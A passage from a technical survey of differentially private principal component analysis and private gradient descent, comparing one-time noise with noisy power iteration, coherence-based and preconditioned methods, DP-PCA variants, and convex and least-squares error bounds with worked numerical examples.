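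A single round of power iteration on the same data needs exactly this much noise per coordinate. A run of T rounds needs √T times as much, but its noise partly cancels across rounds, whereas multiplying by the noisy matrix repeats the same error every time. These two effects nearly offset each other because T is about λ₁/(λ₁ − λ₂) times a logarithm. The one-time method's error is smaller by a factor of roughly the square root of that logarithm. In the previous section's example with ten million people, one-time noise gives a tangent of about 0.04 at the same ε and δ, compared with 0.07 for ordinary power iteration and 0.05 with momentum.

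In general, the squared sine of the angle between the output and the leading eigenvector is at most of order

d / (ε²(λ₁ − λ₂)²),

up to logarithmic factors. Dwork and her coauthors measured the error by how far the variation along the output falls short of λ₁. As Nguyen and colleagues recount, this shortfall is of order √d, and no private algorithm can improve on it for worst-case data by more than logarithmic factors.

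An iterative algorithm can therefore do better only if the data are easier than the worst case and it doesn't need too many rounds. Power iteration needs about 1/κ rounds, where κ = (λ₁ − λ₂)/λ₁ is the relative eigengap. Nguyen and colleagues suggest releasing the whole matrix when 1/κ exceeds d, because power iteration would then need more than d products of d numbers each, which is more than the d² entries in the matrix.

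The one-time method also needs much more memory. With a million attributes, the noisy matrix has 10¹² entries, or 8 terabytes at eight bytes each. Having many zeros in the original matrix doesn't reduce this, because the added noise makes them nonzero. Power iteration stores only a few vectors besides the data.

### Finding communities in a network

Network data allow a direct comparison of the two approaches. Let A have a 1 wherever two of n nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. Its k leading eigenvectors give each node k coordinates, and a standard clustering program then groups nodes with similar coordinates into communities. Neighbouring networks differ in one link. After the two-community study by Koskela and colleagues, Koskela, Seif and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Spectral Graph Clustering*, extended the comparison to any number of communities and added a third method,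 which flips each possible link at random and then shuffles the order of the nodes. Writing Δ for the eigengap λₖ − λₖ₊₁, they give these rates, up to logarithmic factors:

| | One-time Gaussian noise | Noisy power iteration | Random flips and shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of misplaced nodes | k/(ε²Δ²) | k³/(ε²Δ³) | k/(n(e^ε − 1)²Δ²) |
| Memory | n² | n for sparse networks | n² |

The middle rate omits a factor of λₖ that appears in the paper's detailed lemma, and this changes the ranking. One of the paper's test networks has 600 nodes in three communities, with a link probability of 0.5 within a community and 0.1 between communities, so λ₃ is about 80 and Δ about 60. According to the table, the error bound for power iteration is about 0.15 times the bound for one-time noise. With λₖ restored, it is about 12 times the bound for one-time noise, so one-time noise has the smaller theoretical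 error bound. Koskela and colleagues note that the order can reverse in practice, because each multiplication by A amplifies the leading eigenvectors relative to the noise.

Random flips do better than both at small ε, even without shuffling. For ε = 1, each flip has a probability of 1/(e + 1), or 27%. After rescaling to remove the bias, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.96 per entry. Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of about 4 for the same ε and the δ of 1/n² used in the experiments. On 600 nodes, the noise from the flips has a spectral norm of about 47, which is less than the eigengap of 60. The Gaussian noise has a spectral norm of about 196, which is large enough to hide the communities.

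The experiments covered two artificial networks, two Facebook friendship networks and a citation network, with 484 to 2,708 nodes and 100 runs per setting. Flips with shuffling made the fewest errors throughout. On a harder artificial network with ten communities, accuracy dropped sharply for both power iteration, limited to five rounds, and a projected Gaussian mechanism. The experiments used this mechanism in place of plain one-time noise, so they don't show which of the two main approaches is better.

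The claimed benefit of shuffling is doubtful. For 600 nodes, the flips alone give a privacy loss of 1.52, which the theorem lowers to 0.85 for the shuffled network. But its proof compares only one column of the released matrix and ignores what the other columns reveal about the order of the nodes. An attacker who knows all the other links might match them to the released network and recover that order. Besides, anyone who wants to know which community a named person belongs to needs the original order back. Restoring it gives the same result as clustering the unshuffled network, for which only the loss of 1.52 is guaranteed.

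### How coherence lowers the noise

One-time noise must hide a record at its full length, in all d directions. Power iteration reveals less, because person i's contribution aᵢ(aᵢᵀx) depends on how far their record aᵢ extends along the current vector x. Once x is close to the leading eigenvector v₁, most contributions may be short.

Each person's share of the variation along v₁ is (aᵢ·v₁)²/λ₁, and the n shares add up to 1. The largest share, h, is one measure of coherence and lies between 1/n and 1. When x equals v₁, no contribution is longer than √(λ₁h), which is at most 1 because no record is longer than 1.

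With 10,000 people, λ₁ = 100 and equal shares, every contribution has length at most 0.1, so noise scaled to this length is one tenth of the worst-case noise. If one record of length 1 points along v₁, then λ₁h is 1 and coherence gives no benefit. Using the smaller noise is difficult because privacy must hold for every dataset, h is private, and x starts far from v₁.

### From single entries to whole records

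In 2013, Moritz Hardt and Aaron Roth proved the first bounds based on coherence, for neighbouring matrices that differ in one entry. They found one singular vector at a time, removed it from the matrix and repeated the search. Le and colleagues point out that their guarantee gets worse when the first singular value is much larger than the last one wanted. Hardt and Price avoided this problem by updating all the vectors together.

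For computing p vectors at once, Hardt and Price bounded the sensitivity by √p times the largest coordinate of any vector. In *Differentially private and decentralized randomized power method*, Nicolas, Maouche and colleagues (2024) replaced this with the length of the longest row in the d × p matrix of current vectors, which is never larger. For ten random perpendicular vectors in 10,000 dimensions, the bound falls from about 0.14 to 0.06, so the noise drops by more than half. Nicolas and colleagues also found that Hardt and Roth's privacy proof contained mistakes that later papers had repeated. Their new proof supports the usual noise formula and covers ε above 1.

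Their privacy definition also covers changes to several entries of A at once. In a recommender system, A records how often the same users chose each pair of items, so a single choice by one user changes several entries. However, the definition limits the sum of the absolute values in each row of the change, and whole records can exceed that limit by a factor of about √d.

d'Orsi and Novikov (2025), in *Tight Differentially Private PCA via Matrix Coherence*, weakened the requirement on the data instead. Earlier bounds needed low coherence in all singular vectors, including the ones nobody wants to release. A matrix with a 1 in every entry plus 1/n on the diagonal fails that test, although its leading eigenvector spreads evenly over all coordinates. d'Orsi and Novikov measure coherence only for the vectors to be released. Their algorithm doesn't iterate. It privately estimates the eigengap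 and the coherence, computes the leading singular vectors exactly, and adds noise scaled to those estimates.

The new error bound depends only on the gap between consecutive singular values, while the bound for the power method also grows with the ratio of the singular value to that gap. d'Orsi and Novikov illustrate the difference with a hidden direction that is barely strong enough to detect. For 1,000 coordinates and a million samples, the new bound is about 0.03 and the power method's is about 0.18, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a billion samples, the signal at the limit of detection is much weaker. The new bound is still 0.03, but the power method's reaches 1, which is too large to guarantee any accuracy.

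None of these coherence results covers the replacement of a whole record of length up to 1 without a large increase in error. Nguyen and colleagues gave the first that does, for a single eigenvector, in 2026. Their power iteration filters the records with thresholds that adapt to the coherence, so nobody needs to know h in advance. The algorithm is private on every dataset, and only its accuracy depends on h. If the eigengap is large enough, its squared sine is at most of order

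(d + 1/κ) · λ₁h / (ε²(λ₁ − λ₂)²).

When 1/κ is below d, this improves on Analyze Gauss by a factor of about λ₁h. When 1/κ is above d, the second term dominates, which is why the rule for choosing between the two methods compares 1/κ with d. The rule is somewhat too conservative for data with low coherence. If λ₁h is 0.01, the adaptive bound stays smaller until 1/κ reaches about 100d. The guarantee holds with probability just under 3/4.

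### Preconditioning for several eigenvectors

When a method computes k eigenvectors, person i's contribution near the target has one component for each eigenvector j, proportional to √λⱼ. The largest eigenvalue therefore determines how much noise the method adds, but its tolerance for that noise depends on λₖ, the smallest of the k eigenvalues.

Suppose 10,000 people have equal shares of the variation along two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 6,400 and 64. Each person's components are then 0.8 and 0.08, so the noise must scale with a contribution of length 0.80. In the second direction, all the contributions sum to only 64, so the ratio of noise scale to signal is 0.013.

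In November 2026, Le and colleagues solved this problem with a two-stage algorithm that rescales the k directions before clipping. Such a rescaling is called a preconditioner.

First, it spends half of the privacy budget on Analyze Gauss and takes the k leading eigenvectors of the noisy matrix as its starting point X, a d × k matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. Then it repeats these steps:

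1. Compute the k × k matrix XᵀAX, which measures the variation along the current directions, and add symmetric Gaussian noise.
2. Raise every eigenvalue of the result that is below a threshold to that threshold, which is about the size of the noise. This removes values that are negative or too small to trust.
3. Compute B, the inverse square root of this matrix. Multiplying by B shrinks directions with a lot of variation more than directions with little.
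4. For each person, compute the k numbers aᵢᵀXB, clip them to a total length of R, and multiply the record aᵢ by them.
5. Add up these contributions over all people, add Gaussian noise scaled to R, and make the columns perpendicular again to get the next X.

Without noise and clipping, B would not affect the result. It only mixes and rescales the columns of AX, so AXB spans the same subspace. But B changes the length of each person's contribution. At the exact eigenvectors, it divides the j-th component by √λⱼ, which leaves only the square roots of the person's shares.

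In the example, each component becomes 0.01, so a contribution now scales with 0.014. The signal in the second direction also falls, but by much less, from 64 to 8. The ratio of noise scale to signal is now 0.0018, about seven times smaller.

Most of the proof shows that clipping stays inactive. For this, Le and colleagues bound how strongly any single record can align with the unwanted part of X, starting from the random noise of the first stage and following it through every round. With high probability, R can be as small as √k times the largest entry of any left singular vector, up to logarithmic factors. The entries of these vectors are the square roots of people's shares. If H is the largest share along any eigenvector, the final squared sine of the largest angle is at most of order

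(dkλₖH + 1) / (ε²(λₖ − λₖ₊₁)²).

This bound has no 1/κ term, so a very small relative eigengap no longer makes the iterative method worse. The choice between one release and many rounds then depends on coherence rather than the number of rounds. However, H covers all the eigenvectors and can be larger than h, which covers only the first.

The method also relies on Analyze Gauss, the one-time noise alternative, for its first stage. The theorem requires an eigengap of at least about √d/ε, which is large enough for Analyze Gauss to find a roughly correct subspace by itself. Preconditioned iteration can therefore refine an estimate from one-time noise, but it does not help when one-time noise fails. It also loses the memory advantage of iteration, because the first stage needs the full d × d matrix. R depends on private data, so the algorithm tries several values and privately selects among the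 outputs, as it does for the number of rounds.

### The bounds in numbers

Nguyen and colleagues compare the methods when the relative gap is constant, coherence is as low as possible and λ₁ is about n/d. The table gives the bounds for whole-record privacy at d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Squared sine | Value | Useful only if n exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
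| Analyze Gauss | d³/(ε²n²) | 0.01 | d^1.5/ε = 1,000 |
| d'Orsi and Novikov, converted to whole records | d²/(ε²n) | 1 | d²/ε² = 10,000 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | d²/(ε²n²) | 0.0001 | d/ε = 100 |
| Le and colleagues | d²/(ε²n²) | 0.0001 | d^1.5/ε = 1,000 |

The value of 1 in the second row means no guarantee, but this is the result of applying the method to the rectangular table of records. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that applying the method to A instead gives the same bound as Analyze Gauss. The method in the last row has a stricter requirement on n than its error formula suggests, because of its first stage.

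The constants matter a great deal at this size. If λ₁ is 100 and the other eigenvalues are all 25, then with exact accounting at δ = 10⁻⁵, one-time noise has a standard deviation of 3.7, and the squared sine is about 0.25 instead of 0.01.

The gain from coherence also shrinks in lower dimensions. If people's components along v₁ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest of 10,000 is about 0.4. A clipping bound that leaves every component unchanged must therefore be about 0.4, which gives a sensitivity bound of 0.8 under replacement. Power iteration without clipping has a sensitivity of 1, so clipping reduces the noise by only a fifth. For a million people in 10,000 dimensions, the same calculation gives a sensitivity bound of about 0.1, a tenfold reduction. Coherence is thus mainly useful in high dimensions, where the worst-case noise is also most harmful.

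### Noise that follows the data's own variation

An algorithm can also add less noise when the records are independent samples from a population. If every record is either v or −v plus a small random deviation, the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ are almost the same for everyone, so replacing one record barely changes their average. An algorithm that clips contributions around zero can't benefit from this similarity, because its clipping bound must cover the large part that everyone shares.

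Xiyang Liu, Weihao Kong, Prateek Jain and Sewoong Oh removed this inefficiency in 2022 with DP-PCA, a private version of Oja's algorithm for one eigenvector. It makes a single pass over disjoint batches. In each batch it privately estimates a typical contribution and how widely the others spread around it. It then clips around that centre, with noise scaled to the spread. For normally distributed records, the squared sine is at most of order

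d/(nκ²) + d²/(ε²n²κ²).

The first term is the sampling error and the second is the error added by privacy. According to Nguyen and colleagues, this rate is optimal, but the proof requires either ε below about 1/√n or a sample size of at least e^(1/κ²), which is 72 billion at κ = 0.2. Their method needs only a few thousand people for κ = 0.2, d = 100 and ε = 1, again ignoring constants and logarithms, but its error has an additional term of order d/(ε²n²κ³) when κ is small.

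Düngler and Sanyal extended DP-PCA to k eigenvectors in 2025 by finding one direction, removing it and repeating. In November 2026 they replaced this procedure with an algorithm that updates all k directions together. It uses one centre and one spread estimate for the whole d × k contribution, so it does not have to divide its data and privacy budget among k searches.

The joint update had been hard to analyse because the standard theorem for Oja's algorithm with several vectors requires each batch to contribute a symmetric matrix. Independent noise on a d × k product generally doesn't correspond to any symmetric d × d matrix. Düngler and Sanyal instead add symmetric k × k noise inside the current subspace and independent noise outside it. The sum has the same distribution as GQ, where Q holds the current vectors and G is a symmetric Gaussian matrix independent of Q. Each round is then equivalent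 to adding noise to the whole matrix, as Analyze Gauss does, but the algorithm reveals only k columns and can scale the noise to those.

The table compares the errors, measured as the distance between the true and estimated subspaces. It leaves out eigenvalues, constants and logarithms, and uses d = 100, k = 5, n = 10,000 and ε = 1.

| Source of error | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, without privacy | √(dk/n) | 0.22 |
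| Privacy, fixed-dataset methods with clipping | d^1.5·k/(εn) | 0.5 |
| Privacy, one direction at a time | d·k^1.5/(εn) | 0.11 |
| Privacy, joint update | dk/(εn) | 0.05 |

The joint update brings the privacy error well below the sampling error. No private algorithm can improve on the last rate in general. T. Tony Cai, Dong Xia and Mengyue Zha proved in 2024 that, for normally distributed data whose eigenvalues beyond the k-th are all equal, the error is at least of order

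√(λ₁λₖ₊₁)/(λₖ − λₖ₊₁) · (√(dk/n) + dk/(εn)).

The joint update's error depends on d, k, n and ε in the same way as this lower bound, but it depends differently on the eigenvalues. Its sampling term has the factor λ₁/(λₖ − λₖ₊₁), and its privacy term has the same factor raised to the power 1.5. If the first k eigenvalues are 10 and the rest are 1, these factors are 1.11 and 1.17, while the corresponding factor in the lower bound is 0.35.

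Düngler and Sanyal close this gap with a second phase, which runs on fresh records. When the estimate is nearly right, the part of each update inside the current subspace only rotates the k vectors within it, and only the perpendicular part moves the subspace. The second phase therefore discards the part inside the subspace before estimating the spread. That part has fluctuations of order λ₁, while the perpendicular part has fluctuations of order √(λ₁λₖ₊₁), which can be far smaller. Scaling the noise to the smaller value makes the error match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, provided the k leading eigenvalues are of similar size.

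In simulations with ten trials per setting, the joint update had lower error than the earlier single-pass methods, two versions of Analyze Gauss and a noisy power method. Its error stayed lower when Düngler and Sanyal varied the dimension, the eigengap, the noise in the data, the number of people and k. The second phase reduced the error further once the first had come close enough.

These tests used artificial data that followed the model the theory assumes, which favours methods designed for that model. They also used ε = 1 with δ = 0.01. With more than 100 people, this δ exceeds 1/n and is too large for a meaningful guarantee. A realistic δ would require more noise in all the methods, so the simulations are better evidence for the methods' ranking than for their error levels.

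### Nearly equal eigenvalues

All these rates grow without limit as the eigengap shrinks to zero. Like Ene and Nguyen, Gu and colleagues removed this dependence in September 2026 by changing the goal. In one version of their goal, the output's squared components along eigenvectors with eigenvalues below (1 − γ)λ₁ must sum to at most ζ, where γ and ζ are tolerances.

For normally distributed records, their private version of Oja's algorithm needs about

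d/(γ²ζ) + d/(εγ√ζ)

people, up to logarithmic factors. For streams of general random matrices, Gu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm, private or not, can achieve this goal with fewer samples than their non-private method by more than logarithmic factors, apart from lower-order terms. In the private bound, the second term is lower than DP-PCA's by about √γ. Reading all the records in every round instead of using disjoint batches accounts for the saving. The result covers one direction only and assumes that λ₁ is public.

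In theory, the term that privacy adds is √d times smaller for the iterative method than for Analyze Gauss, because it grows with d instead of d^1.5. Gu and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation with 5,000 dimensions and 10 to 100 million artificial records. The leading eigenvalues were 1, 0.99 and 0.98, and the rest were below 0.95. They set ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ and ran three copies of the iterative algorithm for 500 rounds each. Over 20 trials per setting, the iterative method had a lower average error than Analyze Gauss. The advantage was clearer at γ = 0.05 than at 0.25 and shrank as the number of records grew.

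With 3,000 dimensions and the same settings, however, Analyze Gauss had the lower error. The predicted advantage of √d is 55 at 3,000 dimensions and 71 at 5,000, so constants and logarithms must offset a factor of about that size. Much of this factor comes from the noise formula. At 5,000 dimensions and 10 million records, each coordinate of a noisy product receives about ten times as much noise as one-time noise would add. The iterative method has the lower error there only because it averages this noise over hundreds of rounds.

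Sampling error also limits the gain from better privacy methods. For γ = 0.05, ζ = 0.1 and 5,000 dimensions, the rates give a sampling term of about 20 million people and a privacy term of 22 million for Analyze Gauss or 0.3 million for the iterative method. Eliminating the privacy term would therefore only halve the number of people Analyze Gauss requires.

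## The accuracy of private gradient descent on convex problems

Unlike power iteration, gradient descent moves its parameters only a short distance in each round, which the designer controls through the step size η. Smaller steps let the noise from many rounds cancel. For convex losses, the effect of the number of rounds T on accuracy can then be derived in full. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with the losses used in linear and logistic regression. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum.

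### Error against the number of rounds

Suppose the parameters w must stay in a convex set of diameter D, and no record's gradient is longer than L, so clipping is unnecessary. Each round computes the average gradient g over all n records and adds normal noise z with standard deviation s in every coordinate. It then takes a step and projects the result back onto the set, an operation written Π:

w ← Π(w − η(g + z)).

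After T rounds, the algorithm releases the average of the parameters from all rounds. Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020) start from this version in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*.

Let F be the average loss and w* the best parameters in the set. Projection never moves a point further from w*, so after one round the squared distance to w* is at most

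‖w − w*‖² − 2η(g + z)·(w − w*) + η²‖g + z‖².

The noise has mean zero and is independent of w, so on average it drops out of the middle term. In the last term it adds its own squared length, which makes the expected value of ‖g + z‖² at most L² + ds². Convexity means that g·(w − w*) is at least F(w) − F(w*), the excess loss of the current parameters. When we add up the inequalities for all T rounds, the intermediate distances cancel and only the first remains, which is at most D². The average excess loss over the rounds is therefore at most

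D²/(2ηT) + η(L² + ds²)/2.

The first term is the error from starting far from the optimum, and the second is the error from taking imprecise steps. Convexity also ensures that the loss at the averaged parameters is no higher than the average of the losses at each step. The best step size is D/√(T(L² + ds²)), which makes the two terms sum to D√((L² + ds²)/T).

Privacy determines s. Replacing one record changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n, so a total zero-concentrated budget of ρ requires s² = 2TL²/(n²ρ). Substituting this gives

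excess loss ≤ DL · √(1/T + 2d/(n²ρ)).

The privacy term does not contain T because the noise variance must grow in proportion to T and averaging divides it by T, as in the middle term of the power iteration bound. The table uses n = 10,000, d = 1,000, D = L = 1 and ρ = 0.5 (equivalently, μ = 1).

| Rounds T | 1/T | 2d/(n²ρ) | Bound on excess loss | Length of the noise in one round | Gradients computed |
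|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.100 | 0.06 | 1 million |
| 25,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00004 | 0.0089 | 1.0 | 250 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00004 | 0.0064 | 6.3 | 10 billion |

The bound never falls below 0.0063, however many rounds are run. Its two terms are equal at T = n²ρ/(2d), or 25,000 rounds, when the noise is as long as the longest possible gradient. Running a million rounds instead takes 40 times the computation and lowers the bound by only 28%. Doubling the number of people would halve the lowest possible bound, but the two terms would not be equal until 100,000 rounds.

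Extra rounds worsen the accuracy bound unless the step size shrinks. Keeping the step size that suits 25,000 rounds while running a million at the same total privacy budget raises the bound from 0.0089 to 0.092.

The formula covers the release of every round. Altschuler and Talwar's plateau in privacy loss applies only to the final parameters, so it does not help an algorithm that releases an average. Published noise formulas also need checking, because Song and colleagues define neighbouring datasets by replacement, but their formula matches a sensitivity of L/n and gives half as much noise as this derivation.

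### Lower bounds and strongly convex losses

No other private algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that if δ is well below 1/n, the excess loss on some dataset is at least of order

DL · min(1, √d/(εn)).

The privacy term derived above is about DL√(8d ln(1/δ))/(εn) in the same units. It differs from the lower bound by a factor of √(8 ln(1/δ)), which is 9.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and by the lower bound's unspecified constant.

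The proof uses an accurate private training algorithm to solve a simpler problem, the private release of column averages. Every record a has entries of ±1/√d, the loss on it is −a·w, and the parameters w lie in a ball of radius 1. The best w then points along the mean of the records. If the mean has length h, any w at distance r from the best one has an excess loss of at least hr²/2. An algorithm whose excess loss was always small enough would therefore output a w close to the best one, revealing the approximate direction of the mean. Multiplying this output by h, which is known in advance for the datasets in the proof, would give accurate averages of all d columns.

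Mark Bun, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan had already ruled this out for datasets whose mean has length about √d/(εn). They used fingerprinting codes, which are datasets built so that any accurate set of column averages reveals at least one record. The private output must therefore stay at a constant distance from the best w, and its excess loss is of order h, or √d/(εn).

Bassily and colleagues matched this bound up to logarithmic factors with noisy gradient descent that uses one random record per round for n² rounds. Earlier guarantees were worse by a factor of √n for losses with sharp corners, such as those used for medians and support vector machines. With δ = 0, the best possible rate rises to d/(εn). Their algorithm for that case samples parameters, giving higher probability to those with lower loss, instead of using noisy gradients.

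Strong convexity improves the rate. With minimum curvature m and a step size of 1/(mt) in round t, the excess loss is at most of order

(L²/m) · (1/T + 2d/(n²ρ)) · ln T.

Apart from the logarithm, this is the earlier expression without its square root. For L = m = 1, the privacy term in the example falls from 0.0063 to 0.00004, ignoring constants and logarithms. The matching lower bound, of order d/(ε²n²), uses the loss ½‖w − a‖². The excess loss at w is exactly half the squared distance between w and the mean, so the limit on the accuracy of private column averages applies directly.

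### Unseen data and fewer gradient computations

A model's users usually care about its loss on new people, not on the training records. In 2019, Raef Bassily, Vitaly Feldman, Kunal Talwar and Abhradeep Thakurta established the best possible excess risk for new records from the same population. Its order is

DL · (1/√n + √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn)).

The first term is the sampling error, which is present even without privacy. In the example it is 0.01, which is larger than the lowest training error of 0.0063, so sampling error would mask the improvement in training error from a run of a million rounds. Up to constants and logarithms, privacy does not increase the error while d is below about ε²n. For strongly convex losses, the two terms become 1/n and d/(ε²n²).

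A low training loss does not guarantee this rate, because the general argument for extending it to unseen data allows the two losses to differ by about √(d/n), or 0.32 in the example. The 2019 algorithm avoids this difference by ensuring that a single record barely changes its output, but it needs many gradient computations. Feldman, Koren and Talwar (2020), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reached the same accuracy for smooth losses in about one pass over the data. For losses with corners, Asi, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, later reduced the number of gradient computations further. The last column is for n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants.

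| Goal | Algorithm | Gradients needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Bassily and colleagues, 2014 | n² | 100 million |
| Unseen data, smooth losses | 2019 algorithm | min(n^1.5, n^2.5/d) | 1 million |
| Unseen data, smooth losses | Feldman and colleagues | min(n, n²/d) | 10,000 |
| Unseen data, losses with corners | 2019 algorithm | n^4.5 | 10¹⁸ |
| Unseen data, losses with corners | Feldman and colleagues | n² | 100 million |
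| Unseen data, losses with corners | Asi and colleagues | n^1.5 | 1 million |

Feldman and colleagues describe two ways to save computation for smooth losses. The first makes a single pass over the data with growing batches. Under amplification by iteration, people in the last rounds have the least protection because less noise is added after their data is used, but a larger batch reduces each person's effect on the average gradient. If the batch size in round t is proportional to 1/√(T − t + 1), the two effects exactly balance and everyone has the same privacy guarantee. Over 10,000 rounds, the last batch is 100 times as large as the first. The guarantee covers only the final parameters, and Feldman and colleagues show that the average of the parameters from all rounds can reveal far more. They therefore need a schedule of step sizes that makes the final parameters as accurate as the average.

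The other method narrows the search for the best parameters in phases. Suppose they lie within a distance R of the current point. The algorithm runs SGD without noise for one pass over a fresh part of the data, then adds Gaussian noise to the result. Replacing one record moves that result by only about R/√n, while the next phase has just half the distance to search even if the noise is nearly as large as R/2. A logarithmic number of phases is enough, and their privacy losses do not accumulate because each phase uses different records.

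Both methods require the gradient to change by at most a constant times (L/D) · min(√n, n√(2ρ/d)) per unit of distance. In the example, this limit is that constant times 100L/D, which is a mild restriction.

### When the number of parameters matters less

The dimension d appears in the derivation only in ds², the squared length of the noise. In a generalised linear model, where the loss depends on w only through aᵢᵀw, every gradient is a multiple of a record aᵢ. If the records span only r dimensions, noise outside that subspace moves w without changing the loss on any record. The run is then equivalent to noisy gradient descent in r dimensions, so r replaces d in the bound.

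With a million parameters, 10,000 people and ρ = 0.5, the privacy term is 0.2 for D = L = 1. If the records span 100 dimensions, it is 0.002. Song and colleagues prove this rate and a matching lower bound. They assume that w can take any value, so the distance from the starting point to the best parameters replaces D. On a bounded set, the result fails because noise in irrelevant directions can push w to the boundary, and projection then changes the relevant directions too. The lower bound of Bassily and colleagues uses linear losses, which are generalised linear models, on a ball, so the explicit dependence on d is unavoidable there.

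With clipping, the same rate holds for a different loss. In the toy problem with records −3, −3 and 9, clipping at C turns each squared loss into a Huber loss, which is quadratic within a distance C of the record and linear beyond it. At C = 1, the algorithm settles at −2.5, which minimises the sum of these Huber losses. Song and colleagues show that clipping has a similar effect in every convex generalised linear model. More rounds therefore bring the parameters closer to the minimum of the clipped loss rather than the minimum of the original loss.

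In 2020, two groups extended the idea to other convex losses by using public data to find the subspace that contains the gradients. Another approach is to limit the sum of the parameters' absolute values, as LASSO regression does. Asi and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently smooth losses, the privacy term is then of order (ln d/(εn))^(2/3) when this is smaller than √d/(εn). For 10,000 people, a million parameters and ε = 1, the first expression is about 0.012 and the second is 0.1.

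### Least squares in high dimensions

Worst-case bounds omit constants and give little information when d is a fixed fraction of n. Two analyses from 2025 calculate the error of linear regression in that setting. Each record contains random features and a label equal to a linear function of those features plus noise.

For data that vary to a similar degree in every direction, least squares is smooth and strongly convex, so the starting error shrinks by a constant factor per round. *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression* (2024) therefore needs only about ln(nρ/d) full-data rounds. It uses a fixed step size of 1/4 and releases the last parameters, whose noise has a standard deviation of at most s. Since s grows as √T, more rounds make the result noisier, and the run should stop soon after the starting error becomes negligible. The paper sets the clipping bound high enough that clipping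 almost never happens, which simplifies the proof but adds noise that multiplies the privacy term by a power of ln n.

Bombari, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates*, removed that factor by allowing clipping bounds below the typical length of a gradient. Their algorithm reads each record once, with a step size that falls in inverse proportion to the round number. As n and d grow together, its error follows a system of d differential equations, which they solve closely enough to find the best clipping bound and step sizes. The resulting excess risk is of order

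d/n + (d/n)²/(2ρ),

and they prove that no private algorithm has a better worst-case rate. For d/n = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the terms are 0.1 and 0.01. An extra factor of (ln n)² would raise the second to about 0.85 at n = 10,000. With a single pass, more rounds require more people. Ten times as many people at the same d would reduce the terms to 0.01 and 0.0001.

If the variation in the data along each direction falls as a power of that direction's rank, the error falls as a power of d/n, with an exponent that depends on the privacy budget. Bombari and colleagues found that these predictions matched results on simulated data, handwritten digits and California house prices.

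Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, study a single pass without clipping but with a small penalty on large parameters. They derive an exact equation for the error after every round, as the sum of the error of gradient descent without randomness, the fluctuations from drawing single records, and the effect of the privacy noise. In simulations with 1,000 features, 1,500 records and a constant step size, the error followed the predicted curve. It fell and then levelled off, at a higher value when the noise had standard deviation 1.5 than when it had 1.25 or 1.

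Lin and colleagues kept the noise fixed when they changed the clipping bound, so clipping improved privacy but could not reduce the noise. Their unclipped runs had lower error than runs clipped at 3, 5 or 7, but this need not contradict Bombari and colleagues. Lin and colleagues' privacy figures are estimates, because they calculate the privacy loss for a continuous-time approximation of SGD and conjecture that it has the same distribution as SGD in high dimensions. Bombari and colleagues prove a guarantee for the algorithm itself.

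### Confidence intervals from DP-SGD

Researchers who fit a regression usually want to know how uncertain its coefficients are. Xia, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, answer this for DP-SGD with random batches of fixed size b. They assume a fixed number of parameters, a smooth and strongly convex average loss, gradients of limited sensitivity and slowly shrinking steps. For large n, the averaged parameters are then normally distributed around the true ones, with a covariance matrix of

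V/n + V/(bT) + s²H⁻²/T.

Here H is the curvature matrix of the loss at the true parameters, and V/n is the covariance of the ordinary estimate from the full data. The second term comes from drawing random batches and the third from the privacy noise. With b = 1 and T = n, the second term equals the first, so random batches alone double the variance.

Both extra terms fall as 1/T as long as s stays bounded. With batches of fixed size, the sampling rate is b/n, so the privacy loss depends on b√T/n, and a constant noise level keeps it bounded for up to about n² rounds. Beyond that, the noise variance must grow in proportion to T, and the third term stops shrinking. By then it contributes an error of order 1/(nμ), far below the sampling error of order 1/√n.

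In a simulation with 1,000 records and three features, the squared error at T = n was about twice that of ordinary least squares. By T = n^1.3, or about 7,900 rounds, the two errors were almost the same. Xia and colleagues also compare DP-SGD with full-data gradient descent, which runs for about ln n rounds and has a privacy error of order √T/(nμ). In theory, that error is only √(ln n) times as large as DP-SGD's, a factor of 2.6 for 1,000 records. In their tests, DP-SGD had lower error and was less sensitive to the number of rounds.

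They construct confidence intervals in two ways. The first estimates the covariance matrix privately from the data, which uses additional privacy budget. The second infers the uncertainty from how much the parameters vary during the run. In simulations with 500 to 1,500 records, the first method's intervals were almost as narrow as those without privacy, but in small samples they covered the true value slightly less often than the intended 95%. The second method's intervals reached 95% but were wider. The privacy guarantee in these tests was weak, with μ = 2 for the parameters and another μ = 2 for the covariance, which together give μ = 2.8, or ε above 15 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

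Xia and colleagues also reanalysed a trial with 1,399 Canadian students. Without privacy, a combination of academic support and financial incentives raised the first-year grade average by an estimated 0.143 points, with a standard error of 0.080. The private estimate was 0.196 points, and its standard error was about 50% larger, at 0.118. The second method gave a p-value of 0.015, compared with 0.076 without privacy, so a private analysis can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

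### Non-convex losses

When the loss is not convex, a small gradient does not imply that the loss is close to its minimum. The parameters may have reached a local minimum or a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but other parameters give a lower loss. Theorems for this case therefore bound the length of the gradient instead of the excess loss.

The calculation for full-data descent is similar to the convex one. If the loss is M-smooth, η is at most 1/M and the starting loss is F₀ above the minimum, the average of ‖∇F‖² over the rounds is at most

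2F₀/(ηT) + ηMds².

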